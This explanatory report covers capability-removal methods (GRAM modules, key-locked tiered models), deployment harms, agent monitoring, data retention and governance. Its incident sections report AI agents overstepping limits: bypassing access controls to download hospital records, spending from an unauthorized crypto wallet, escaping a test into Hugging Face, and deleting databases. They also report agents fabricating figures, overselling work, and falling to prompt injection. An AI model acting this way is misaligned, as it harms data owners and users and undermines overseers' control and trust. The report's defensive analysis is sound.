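In July 2026, researchers at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, published a way to produce many differently filtered models from one training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. A gradient specifies how each weight should change after the model has seen a piece of training text. GRAM sends the gradients from virology text mainly to a small part of the network set aside for virology, which the host can later switch off.

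Shilov and colleagues had already confined a model's biology knowledge to one removable part, though the model needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general ability. GRAM has several removable parts, and the host can choose which to keep.

#### How it works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains a large block of artificial neurons called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as the core and places a much smaller block beside it for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is

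h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the input to the layer, E₁ is the core and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. To serve a user who may not have virology, the host sets the virology module's m to 0 in every layer.

Every batch of training text carries a label. When the batch is general text, the core learns from it, and the system occasionally switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with one. When the batch is about virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, but the core does so only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).

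That share is a compromise between removing the sensitive topics thoroughly and keeping the model good at everything else. In tests on children's stories, removal was most thorough when the core never learned from the sensitive text, but the model was worse at everything it was supposed to keep. Letting the core always learn from that text improved the model on every topic, including the ones that were supposed to be removed.

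#### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure ability by loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so they convert them into training time:

CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) / L⁻¹(ℓ(M_BL, D))

Here ℓ(M, D) is the loss of model M on a subject D, and M_BL is an ordinary baseline model trained on everything. L is the baseline's learning curve on that subject, so L⁻¹ gives the training step at which the baseline reached a given loss. For example, if the baseline trained for 100,000 steps and GRAM with virology off predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 60,000, the compute ratio is 0.6. A perfect system would score at least 1 on everything it keeps and 0 on everything it removes.

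No score came close to 0. The first test used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The last column gives the score after the researchers tried to teach the model the removed topics again.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, one model | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
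| Filtering, five models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The score of 0.77 is close to the 0.78 scored by models that had never seen the topic, so it doesn't indicate failure. Predicting a story about aliens mostly takes knowledge of English and a sense of how stories go, and the module holds the rest. In one test prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. GRAM had him find a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and see tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

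#### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The general data consisted of 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Each of the four sensitive subjects added about 40 million tokens. Three were sets of papers, on virology, computer security and networks, and nuclear physics. The fourth was code in Lisp, a rare programming language used to represent a company's private code.

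Switching off a module removed about as much knowledge of a subject as leaving that subject out of training, and performance on general text stayed close to the baseline. Roland and colleagues then trained the models further on roughly half a million tokens of each removed subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as the filtered models, while the unlearned model recovered most of what it had lost.

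The researchers compared five versions of the model, one with only the core and four with one sensitive subject each. Making all five takes five training runs with filtering but only one with GRAM, hence the fivefold saving. One GRAM run can produce 16 versions, because each of the four modules can be on or off. The model performed as well on virology with all four modules on as it did with only the virology module on.

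A simpler method did nearly as well. The developer trains a model without the sensitive text, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each subject. This also takes about as much compute as one training run, and in the main comparison it kept and removed about as much as GRAM did. But its results got worse when several adapters were on at once, and it depended more on good labels than GRAM did.

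To test how the methods handle missing labels, the researchers hid half the labels from a model with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabeled text as general, so the core learned the sensitive subjects and scored 0.85 on them with the add-ons off, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Once GRAM's virology module has specialized, it seems to absorb much of the unlabeled virology too. This is probably GRAM's most useful property, because nobody has perfect labels for trillions of tokens. However, the experiment hid labels without regard to content. A real classifier would more likely miss a particular kind of text, such as old papers or foreign-language forums, and Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

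#### Larger models and larger attacks

The team repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and GRAM fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects as the models grew. The team did only one run at each size above 800 million parameters. GRAM's score on retained virology was oddly high at 5 billion, which the researchers attribute to a change in their training procedure.

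These gaps are relative, and the researchers point out that a larger model with a module switched off is still better at the removed subject than a smaller one. An attacker cares about how much the model helps, not how it compares with a version they can't use. If general ability keeps growing, a future model without its virology module might be better at virology than today's complete models.

The recovery test also got easier to pass as the models grew, because the researchers always retrained on about half a million tokens per subject. That was roughly a fifth of what the baseline had seen on the subject for the smallest model, but only about 0.2% for the largest. Some of the growing resistance must therefore come from the relatively smaller attack. O'Brien and colleagues used almost 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues expect that a better-equipped attacker would recover part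 of the capability, even from a filtered model.

How much this matters depends on who has the weights. On a closed platform, GRAM would mainly protect against jailbreaks, but a thief who copied the complete file would get every module. A developer that publishes weights could first delete the sensitive modules from the file. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed to GRAM as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

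### Tiered Language Models

If the developer deletes a module before release, a vetted laboratory can't use it on its own computers unless the developer sends it separately. A team mostly at Mila and McGill University proposed instead publishing the whole model in one file and locking part of it.

In earlier work from 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, which imitate a weaker model unless the user's request contains a secret password. They found that training on a small number of demonstrations was enough to restore the hidden ability without the password, so the lock blocked the capability only weakly and did not remove it.

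*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build access control into a model's weights. Anyone can run one of its Tiered Language Models as released, and someone with the secret key can rearrange it into a second model with more abilities. The key lists which neurons and attention heads (parts that determine which earlier words the model draws on) to swap between layers. The swaps involve about 5% of the parameters.

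Rearranging an ordinary model breaks it, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the start. The developer trains both on general text but updates the movable 5% only in the keyed arrangement, so the public arrangement learns to rely on the other 95%. The developer then freezes that 95% and trains the movable 5% on private data with the key applied, penalizing any change in the public arrangement's behavior.

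The researchers tested this on three harmless stand-ins for a dangerous capability:

- With 650 million parameters and 4 billion tokens of Spanish, the keyed arrangement steadily improved at Spanish. The public one did not, and its English was unaffected.
- After training on examples of instructions and answers, the keyed arrangement won over 85% of comparisons on a standard test of following instructions, while the public one won about 15%.
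- A model with 180 million parameters memorized 400 invented facts about people. It recalled all of them with the key and none without it.

The method adds only about 11% to the computing needed for training. Updating the second arrangement at every twentieth step adds about 5%. The public arrangement adds about 6% because it learns a little more slowly than an ordinary model and needs more steps to catch up. The method also works with several keys. In one test, three levels of access added German, Turkish and Spanish in turn.

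#### How good the lock is

El Feghali and colleagues tried to extract the 400 facts without the key. They trained the public arrangement on half of them, and it learned those but produced none of the others. Applying part of the key was nearly useless until they had more than 90% of it. They could partly identify the movable parameters from their size, but that doesn't reveal how to rearrange them. They say that they have no proof of security and that a determined attacker could try much more.

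Memorized facts about invented people are also the easiest kind of information to protect, because knowing half of them doesn't help anyone infer the rest. Skills are harder to protect because people can train them back in. The public arrangement learned new facts as fast as an ordinary model, so someone who wanted a Spanish-speaking model could train it on Spanish text without the key. If the locked skill were virology, the key would protect it only to the extent that virology text is hard to collect.

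This approach is attractive for open-weight release because a hospital or laboratory could run the restricted version on its own machines, with its data in house, after receiving a small key file. The researchers estimate that the key for a model with 100 billion parameters would be about 266 kilobytes.

A file that small is also easy to leak. If one employee posts it online, everyone who has downloaded the weights can use the restricted capability, and the developer can't make the leaked file stop working on copies it doesn't control. A closed platform, by contrast, can cancel a stolen login within minutes. With Tiered Language Models, the developer publishes the restricted capability and relies on one secret to keep it blocked, which might be acceptable for licensed data or a company's private code. For a capability that could help cause a pandemic, leaving the module out of the published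 weights seems much safer.

### Skills that come from general reasoning

All these methods assume that a dangerous capability comes from an identifiable body of text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of documents, but works badly for general tendencies such as toxic language. Rathi and Radford note that their filter identifies text about a subject, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model good at it.

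Hacking is probably a bad candidate for this approach. A developer could remove every security paper from the training data, but the data would still include billions of lines of ordinary code and discussions in which programmers explain what went wrong. Removing those too would ruin the model as a programming assistant. Opus 5 got much better at writing exploits without deliberate training on cybersecurity tasks, and Anthropic's attempt to limit the hacking skills of Opus 4.7 had at most a small effect.

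GRAM's cybersecurity result doesn't show whether switching off the module would stop a model from writing exploits, because the module learned from research papers and the test measured how well the model predicted more of them. A model could predict those papers badly and still detect that a function copies more data into a buffer than it can hold. To find out, someone would have to apply GRAM to a model that can write exploits, switch the module off, and count how many exploits the model still writes.

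Biology looks more promising because a filter can remove facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as which mutations turned up in a particular experiment. But the model can still learn those facts from text that a user gives it. Under Roland and colleagues' announcement of GRAM on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether removal would still help once models could learn or rederive whatever was missing. One reply was that the host of a closed model could watch for users who feed it large amounts of virology. Rathi and Radford similarly expect a model that lacks the knowledge for a task to reason about it at length, which would give a classifier more to detect.

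Those answers are reasonable for a closed platform, but they rely again on the classifier, which leaving the knowledge out of the model was supposed to make less important. They don't help with an open-weight model connected to a search engine. The virus-shell test of Mythos-class models suggests that some biology skills may not depend on specialized text at all. Anthropic accepts that some dual-use capabilities may be too intertwined with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

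### What deployed models use

Developers filter training data for released models but reveal little about it. In documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI says it filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", out of the training data for an open-weight model, and there are hints that it did the same for GPT-4o. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do some basic filtering. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or whether the filter worked. Stella Biderman, who helped lead that project, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive". Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the gaps in a model's knowledge result from deliberate filtering.

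Removable modules and secret keys still seem to be confined to research. When Anthropic presented GRAM, it said it had not used the method in any production model and might never do so. Nobody has yet shown that the separation survives the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, and the largest Tiered Language Model had 650 million. Neither team tested its method on a genuinely dangerous skill.

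## Set protection for ordinary workloads

Classifiers, vetting and removable modules keep dangerous capabilities from people who might misuse them. Most users never ask for those capabilities, but a support chatbot can still give a customer the wrong answer, and an agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software) can delete the wrong files. Preventing these mistakes mostly means limiting what the model can access and checking what it does.

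### What people use the models for

In the largest recent study, OpenAI used a language model to sort a million consumer ChatGPT messages a month by topic. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the results.

| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and health questions | 26.1% | 28.1% |
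| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

Looking things up accounts for about another fifth, according to *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026). Work-related messages fell from 51.6% of the total to 32.2%. OpenAI leaves out business accounts and its coding agent, Codex, and many programmers have presumably moved to one or the other, so the drop in programming doesn't mean that people have stopped coding with AI.

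*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that writing is still the largest topic at work, at 39.6% of work-related conversations in OpenAI's data. When OpenAI sorts American work messages by job activity instead of topic, making decisions comes first at 21.6%, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*. A wrong answer does more damage in a decision than in a draft that somebody will edit.

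Claude's users do more programming. In its March Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classed 35% of February's Claude.ai conversations as computing and mathematical tasks. By purpose, 42% of conversations were personal and 12% were coursework. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude also use it for customer service, sales emails and monitoring financial markets. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what they produced. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth.

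These categories are too broad to show how much use involves offensive security or advanced biology, but Fable 5's fallback rate gives a rough upper limit. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback at launch. That figure includes many harmless biology questions, so the share of sessions that needed a dangerous skill was probably far below 5%. However, the classifiers will have missed some of these sessions, and virologists who knew that Fable would block their questions had little reason to try it.

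Science made up just over 7% of Claude use in August 2025, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. Most of that may not be biology. Much of researchers' work with Claude is also fairly ordinary. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of their sessions.

### What goes wrong in ordinary use

The simplest harm is a wrong answer that somebody relies on. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI had asked a routine question about earnings in a California county. The model used exposed login details without authorization, still failed to find the figures, and made them up. Another model had solved a problem by calculation but had been told to cite a web page, so it uploaded a file and cited that, and a reader would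 have seen a plausible answer with a source attached.

Agents can also exaggerate how well they have done a job. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes sloppy work and overselling, mainly on tasks whose results are hard to check. Its author gives agents unusually long and difficult projects and expects to see more of these problems than most users do. There is no good public estimate of how often people act on a wrong answer from a current model.

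Private data can leak without an attacker. Forlini describes another case in which OpenAI had told several agents to use only files on their own machines. When the agents couldn't open one another's files, they uploaded the files to public websites.

Outsiders can deliberately cause a leak by hiding a prompt injection in a document or web page. An agent is a more attractive target than a chatbot because it may be logged in to the user's accounts. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a browser and other software, and found two previously unknown security flaws. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), CAISI's attack got past the product's protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

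Fraud is a more familiar kind of abuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports attempts to use the company's models for fraud and cases in which thieves stole business customers' login details. Stolen logins are harder to spot because the thief uses an account that has already passed every check.

A model may also help with fraud as part of its assigned work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that put models from several developers in charge of high-stakes tasks. Some of them assisted fraud, sabotaged code or mislabeled data. The researchers were looking for failures, so their case studies show what can happen but not how often it happens at an accounting firm, for example.

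### Agents that exceed their instructions

OpenAI began publishing cases of misbehaving agents under a voluntary framework in September 2026. By mid-October it had published 19, most from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Several began with routine assignments. When a government website blocked one model's request for hospital data during a research task, the model bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records. Another model was looking up public data for a dashboard and ended up in internal systems it had no permission to use.

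In June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to make a payment to finish a test. It found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from the wallet. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

Vetting the customer would not have prevented any of this, because the customer was OpenAI, whose staff had no wish to steal hospital data and were presumably as well qualified as anyone to supervise the model. A passport check or a business registration is evidence about the person giving the instructions, so it doesn't help when the instructions are harmless and the model goes beyond them.

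Something similar happened at AISI, and few users are more trustworthy or expert. OpenAI says AISI told it on August 3 that models from OpenAI and another developer had sometimes gone beyond the scope of a routine cybersecurity evaluation. AISI had built the practice networks for the purpose. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* identifies the other developer as Anthropic and reports that agents took unauthorized actions online.

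These cases are limited as evidence about ordinary workloads because many come from training runs and tests, where developers often run unfinished models, sometimes with more freedom than a customer would give them. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish.

Reports from real use are less systematic but support the same conclusion. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) collects complaints from several developers that the model deleted files, and in some cases whole working databases, without being told to. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting against a user's intentions. Its compilers believe that most of the 24 cases taken from public documents happened in real use.

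A larger count comes from conversations that people posted on X. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study of more than 180,000 of them from October 2025 to March 2026 that found 698 credible incidents of scheming or something close to it. That is about 0.4%, but the percentage means very little because people are much more likely to post a conversation in which the model did something alarming than one in which it completed a routine task. The rise over those six months is a bit more informative, since the study found that the number of incidents grew faster than general discussion of AI misbehavior.

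### Which protections help

Vetting can't solve these problems, but a company can use other protections. The table lists the one that best fits each harm.

| Harm | Protection | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer that someone relies on | A person checks it against the source | No good measurement with current models |
| Leaked data | Access to few files and no open internet connection | Follows from the design; no measured effect |
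| Hidden instructions | Fixing software flaws, more robust models, few permissions | Developers' and governments' attack tests |
| Fraud by users or thieves | Misuse filters, secure logins, monitoring of accounts | Tests of filters mostly concern hacking, and none gives an effect on fraud |
| Agents exceeding instructions | Few permissions, isolation, approval of irreversible steps, monitoring | Some evidence for monitoring, little for the rest |

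For agents, a simple formula shows what each protection does. The expected loss over a year is

Loss = n × q × (1 − m) × L

where n is the number of actions the agent takes, q is the chance that an action exceeds its instructions, m is the share of those that somebody or some software stops in time, and L is the average loss from each of the others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agent takes 100,000 actions a year and oversteps once in 10,000, and that each overstep costs $20,000. The company then loses $200,000 a year. A monitor that stops half of the oversteps reduces the loss to $100,000. If the company instead limits the agent's permissions so that no single mistake can cost more than $1,000, it loses at most $10,000.

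The company also needs to know less for the second option. It can hardly estimate q, because q depends on a model that the developer may replace next month, and it can estimate m only by testing. But the company can largely choose L, for example by giving the agent a copy of the database to work on or a payment card with a low limit.

#### Permissions and isolation

Under the principle of limited permissions, an agent gets access only to what its task requires. A program that sorts invoices needs to read invoices, but not the payroll. This is old advice for human employees, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) applies it to coding agents under the name "least agency". Such agents often inherit all of the programmer's access, including passwords for cloud services and commands that destroy data.

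OpenAI's cases show a gap in this approach. Nobody gave the model the cryptocurrency wallet or the login details it used for the question about earnings. It found them because they had been left accessible. Removing a password from an agent's settings is therefore not enough if another copy remains in an old file or on a public page.

Isolation, also called sandboxing, covers part of that gap. The agent runs on a separate machine that can connect only to approved systems, so it can use a stolen password only on those systems. After its incidents, OpenAI blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. It has not published incident rates from before and after the change, so the size of the effect is not publicly known, but the model probably could not have downloaded hospital records without a connection.

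Isolation also makes AI systems less useful. A research assistant works poorly without the internet, and a support chatbot needs access to the order database. In practice, isolation usually means allowing only a short list of connections, and a hostile instruction can still do damage through those.

#### Human approval

Asking a person to approve every step would stop many mistakes if the person paid attention, but someone who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day soon stops reading. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for each hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week, and few people will do that.

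People already supervise coding agents less closely than chatbots. In Anthropic's June figures, the typical conversation that produced a blog post in the chat and office products took 13 exchanges, each a chance for the user to notice a mistake. In Claude Code, which is built for longer independent work, the typical session that produced a blog post contained a single human instruction.

It seems best to require approval only for steps that nobody can undo, such as sending money, deleting the only copy of something, or emailing a thousand customers. A person might see five of these a day and could read them properly. This is a judgment based on how people behave, since no good trial compares selective approval with approval of everything. Backups also help, because they allow deleted files to be restored.

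#### Monitoring and logs

Monitoring is the protection for agents with the best evidence behind it. OpenAI uses a version of GPT-5.4 to review its staff's coding agents. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the system had reviewed tens of millions of interactions and caught every incident that employees had reported, along with some they had missed. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* likewise judges that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 of its cases if the companies had applied it.

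Neither result shows that monitoring catches everything, because the listed incidents are ones somebody noticed, and those are probably also the easiest for software to find. People and software might both miss a model quietly leaving out an awkward result. A company could measure the true catch rate by planting incidents of varying subtlety in its own traffic and counting how many the monitor reports.

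Detection also raises m in the formula only if it comes before the damage. If the monitor reviews a session an hour later, the database is already gone. Late detection can still lower q if the developer uses the findings to retrain the model or fix its instructions.

Investigators also need a record of what the agent saw, what it did and which permissions it had. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and the companies using their models keep such information and give it to investigators on request. How long they keep it matters because incidents can go undiscovered for months. The payment from the cryptocurrency wallet took place on June 26, and OpenAI discovered it in September. A company that deleted its agents' logs after 30 days would no longer have had the logs from the day of the payment.

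#### Misuse filters

Every public model should also have filters against plainly harmful requests, such as those for ransomware or a fake bank website. Narrow filters cause ordinary users little trouble. The published tests of Fable's filters mostly measure hacking, where the filters performed well, but that success doesn't transfer to fraud. A request to write a polite email asking a customer to confirm her details may come from a bank or from someone pretending to be one, so intent is about as hard to judge as it is in security work.

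### Guidance from NIST, AISI and others

NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, has a voluntary framework for organizations to identify, measure and manage the risks of their own AI systems. The framework is sensible and applies to a clinic as well as a bank, but it doesn't specify how much a shop's agent may spend without asking.

CAISI and AISI have contributed more through testing. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent led to a repair within a day, which is a more definite benefit than most guidance provides. After an AISI test went beyond its intended limits, OpenAI called for clearer rules on when to stop an evaluation and whom to notify when something goes wrong. A business could apply both kinds of rule to its own agents, and everyone involved should know who is able to halt an agent.

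In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* passes on more specific advice from that breach for operators of internet-connected systems. Operators should require strong logins, accept connections only from approved addresses, restrict outgoing connections to what is necessary, and treat code or text from outside as untrusted.

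Security staff have given their employers most of this advice for decades. It also protects against other people's agents, which is useful because the hospital data that OpenAI's model downloaded came from a government website whose operator had never been an OpenAI customer. The advice comes without estimates of how much each measure helps, but each one removes a route that an agent has used or could easily use, and none requires knowing anything about the model.

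### The privacy cost of monitoring everyone

A business can monitor its own agents without intruding much on anyone else. Monitoring is more awkward when the model's developer watches every customer to find a few attackers.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Mythos-class models, in force since June, is meant to catch attacks whose individual requests look harmless. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of the same jailbreak prompt, hoping one will work.

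Nearly all the sessions stored under the rule come from users who aren't malicious. On the hypothetical platform with a million sessions a day, 100 of them malicious, a 30-day store holds 30 million sessions, of which 3,000 are malicious. For each session the company wants to find, it keeps 9,999 it has no reason to look at. Some of those contain medical records, unreleased financial accounts or a client's confession to a lawyer.

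By default, nobody at Anthropic can read a stored conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, such as when automated systems have flagged the content. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The company has also promised not to train models on the data. These are good rules, but they protect customers only as long as Anthropic follows them and nobody breaks into its systems.

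Consumer accounts saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected businesses that had negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider analyzes a request and then discards it. Forrester pointed out that using Fable 5 voided such an agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because of privacy rules, including the European Union's GDPR. Those rules generally restrict storage without forbidding it, but a cautious legal department may treat a restriction as a ban.

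Forrester also noted that the 30-day period matches the window in a White House order that set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. It concluded that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" were now adjacent. The matching number is weak evidence for this. Giving officials early access to a model is different from giving them customers' messages, and Anthropic's stated reason for the rule is enough to explain it. Still, courts can demand stored data, which is one reason businesses wanted zero retention.

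#### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic changed its approach in September, when it released Fable 5.1. Its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), keeps the stored conversations in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software still searches a rolling window of those conversations for attempts at hacking or weapons work and for signs of stolen logins. If it finds something, it alerts the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the conversation.

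More than 100 companies, including several of the largest American banks, helped design the system. Many regulated firms already employ people who may lawfully read privileged or confidential material, and wanted those people to handle the alerts. Customers can choose each part of the system separately. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but the cloud provider bills customers for storage. Anthropic planned to make EFS broadly available later in the fall and to let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention until then.

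The Stack notes that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, so Anthropic may have had commercial reasons to move quickly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* adds that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public. Whatever prompted it, the reform looks like an improvement because it removes most of the exposure to Anthropic's staff and keeps the record needed for detection.

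It does move work to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes the alert queue as "now yours to staff". A large bank has a team for this around the clock, but a regional hospital may have only one person, and an alert about a stolen login could arrive while that person is on holiday.

Another doubt is whether EFS can detect attacks that involve several companies. Anthropic justified retention partly by the need to compare activity across accounts, but in its announcement of EFS it doesn't explain whether the software can link a stolen login at one company to a similar one at another when each company holds its own data. If it can't, an attacker who spreads activity thinly across ten companies' accounts would be harder to detect than one who relies on a single account.

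The new terms also exclude subscribers without an enterprise plan, who PYMNTS reports remain under the June policy. A therapist or lawyer who works alone may handle information as sensitive as a bank's but gets less protection for it. For many such users, the simplest solution is a less capable model, because Anthropic's 30-day rule for businesses covers only Mythos-class models, which aren't needed for tasks like summarizing a letter.

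### Sorting five workloads

How much protection a workload needs depends on which capabilities it requires and what the model can access. Capabilities that could help an attacker are a reason to vet the user, while broad access is a reason to limit and supervise the model. Some workloads require little capability that could help an attacker but give the model broad access.

In the table, "baseline" means the public model with its usual filters, few permissions, isolation from systems it doesn't need, logging, and required approval for irreversible steps. "Extra controls" means the same model with hard limits that other software enforces. "Vetted" means access to capabilities that the public model blocks.

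| Workload | Capability needed | Access granted | Harm possible | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support chatbot | Answering questions from company documents | Help pages and the current customer's order | A wrong promise; one customer sees another's data | Baseline |
| Coding assistant | Ordinary programming | One project and a test machine | Deleted files, leaked passwords, insecure code | Baseline |
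| Clinic's summarizer | Accurate reading and summarizing | Records of the patient being seen | A missed allergy; exposure of medical data | Baseline |
| Agent with payment access | Reading invoices and filling in forms | Company money | Payments to a thief or for the wrong amount | Extra controls |
| Penetration-testing firm | Finding and exploiting flaws | Clients' live systems | Damage to a client; an attack on someone else | Vetted, with extra controls |

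Baseline protection is enough for the support chatbot while it can only reply to customers. Its database connection should return only the logged-in customer's order, so that no message can obtain anyone else's. The chatbot needs a higher level of protection once the company lets it issue refunds or change addresses, because a customer who manipulates it can then get money or goods. The company also needs a cap on refunds that the chatbot can't override.

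A coding assistant may occasionally trigger the cybersecurity classifier, which is annoying but doesn't justify vetting the programmer. Where the assistant runs matters more. Deleting everything on a test machine with a backup takes an afternoon to fix, but the same mistake could close the business if the assistant has the password to the live customer database. Access to that database therefore calls for extra controls. If the programmer wants working exploits to test the company's own product, that is a different capability, and the company should apply for vetted access.

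The clinic's summarizer needs no dangerous knowledge, even though the records are full of medical terms. Its main protection is a doctor who checks each summary against the record before relying on it, which works only if she has time. The clinic can also keep any zero-retention agreement it has if it chooses a model outside the 30-day rule. The summarizer would move to a higher tier if it began writing directly to patients' records or ordering prescriptions, because an error could then reach a patient before a doctor had checked it. A request for help with virology research would go through a biology program, since the clinic's good reputation would not make the summarizer's baseline access suitable for that work.

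The payment agent shows why vetting and supervision have to be separate. It has the skills of a junior clerk, and checking the company's registration would not stop a hostile instruction hidden in an invoice. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payments a month, of which 950 are for less than $500 and go to suppliers the company has paid before. If a person spends three minutes on each payment, checking all of them takes 50 hours. Checking only the 50 that are larger or go to someone new takes two and a half hours.

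The bank should enforce those limits rather than the agent, so that the agent can't pay a stranger even if something it reads tricks it. An unchecked payment can then lose at most $500, and a daily cap of a few thousand dollars limits the loss if the agent repeats a mistake many times. The agent could use the baseline controls if it only prepared payments for a person to send. It would need even stricter controls if the company let it add new suppliers on its own, because the supplier list prevents payments to thieves.

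The penetration-testing firm is the only one of the five that needs a restricted capability, so it is the only one that verification helps much. It also needs every protection that the payment agent needs. Its model can break into systems and has permission to break into some of them, and AISI's test showed that models can go beyond the agreed targets even when experts are in charge. The firm should therefore run the model on a machine that can connect only to the client's systems, and have one of its testers approve any step that might take down a live service.

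## Decide who may impose a restriction and when it should end

Developers chose most of the restrictions described so far. Anthropic decided who joined Glasswing and what Fable's classifiers would block, and OpenAI set its own tiers. In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic and asked OpenAI to hold back a launch. By December, six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors. Developers, governments and auditors know different things about a model and have different reasons to restrict or release it.

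| | What it knows | What it gains by restricting | What it gains by allowing release | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's abilities and what customers ask for | A reputation for caution, and an edge over rivals who lack the model | Revenue | Its owners, board and customers |
| Government | Intelligence about attackers, and tests of several companies' models | Fewer attacks, and leverage over the companies | Economic growth, and tools for its own agencies | Voters, legislators and courts |
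| Outside auditor | Whatever the developer lets it examine | Protection from blame if a release goes wrong | Repeat business from a satisfied client | Whoever hires it |

A developer usually decides on restrictions under a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one requires. The developer writes the framework, runs the tests and sells the model, and can rewrite the framework when a test result is inconvenient. A government is less tied to one product, but voters and courts can hold it to account only if it publishes its decisions and reasons. An auditor needs access to the model, which a developer can refuse. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

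One way to reduce these conflicts is to have one body assess a model and another decide whether to block it. In early June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Within days, the government blocked two of Anthropic's models without such an assessment.

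### The order of June 12

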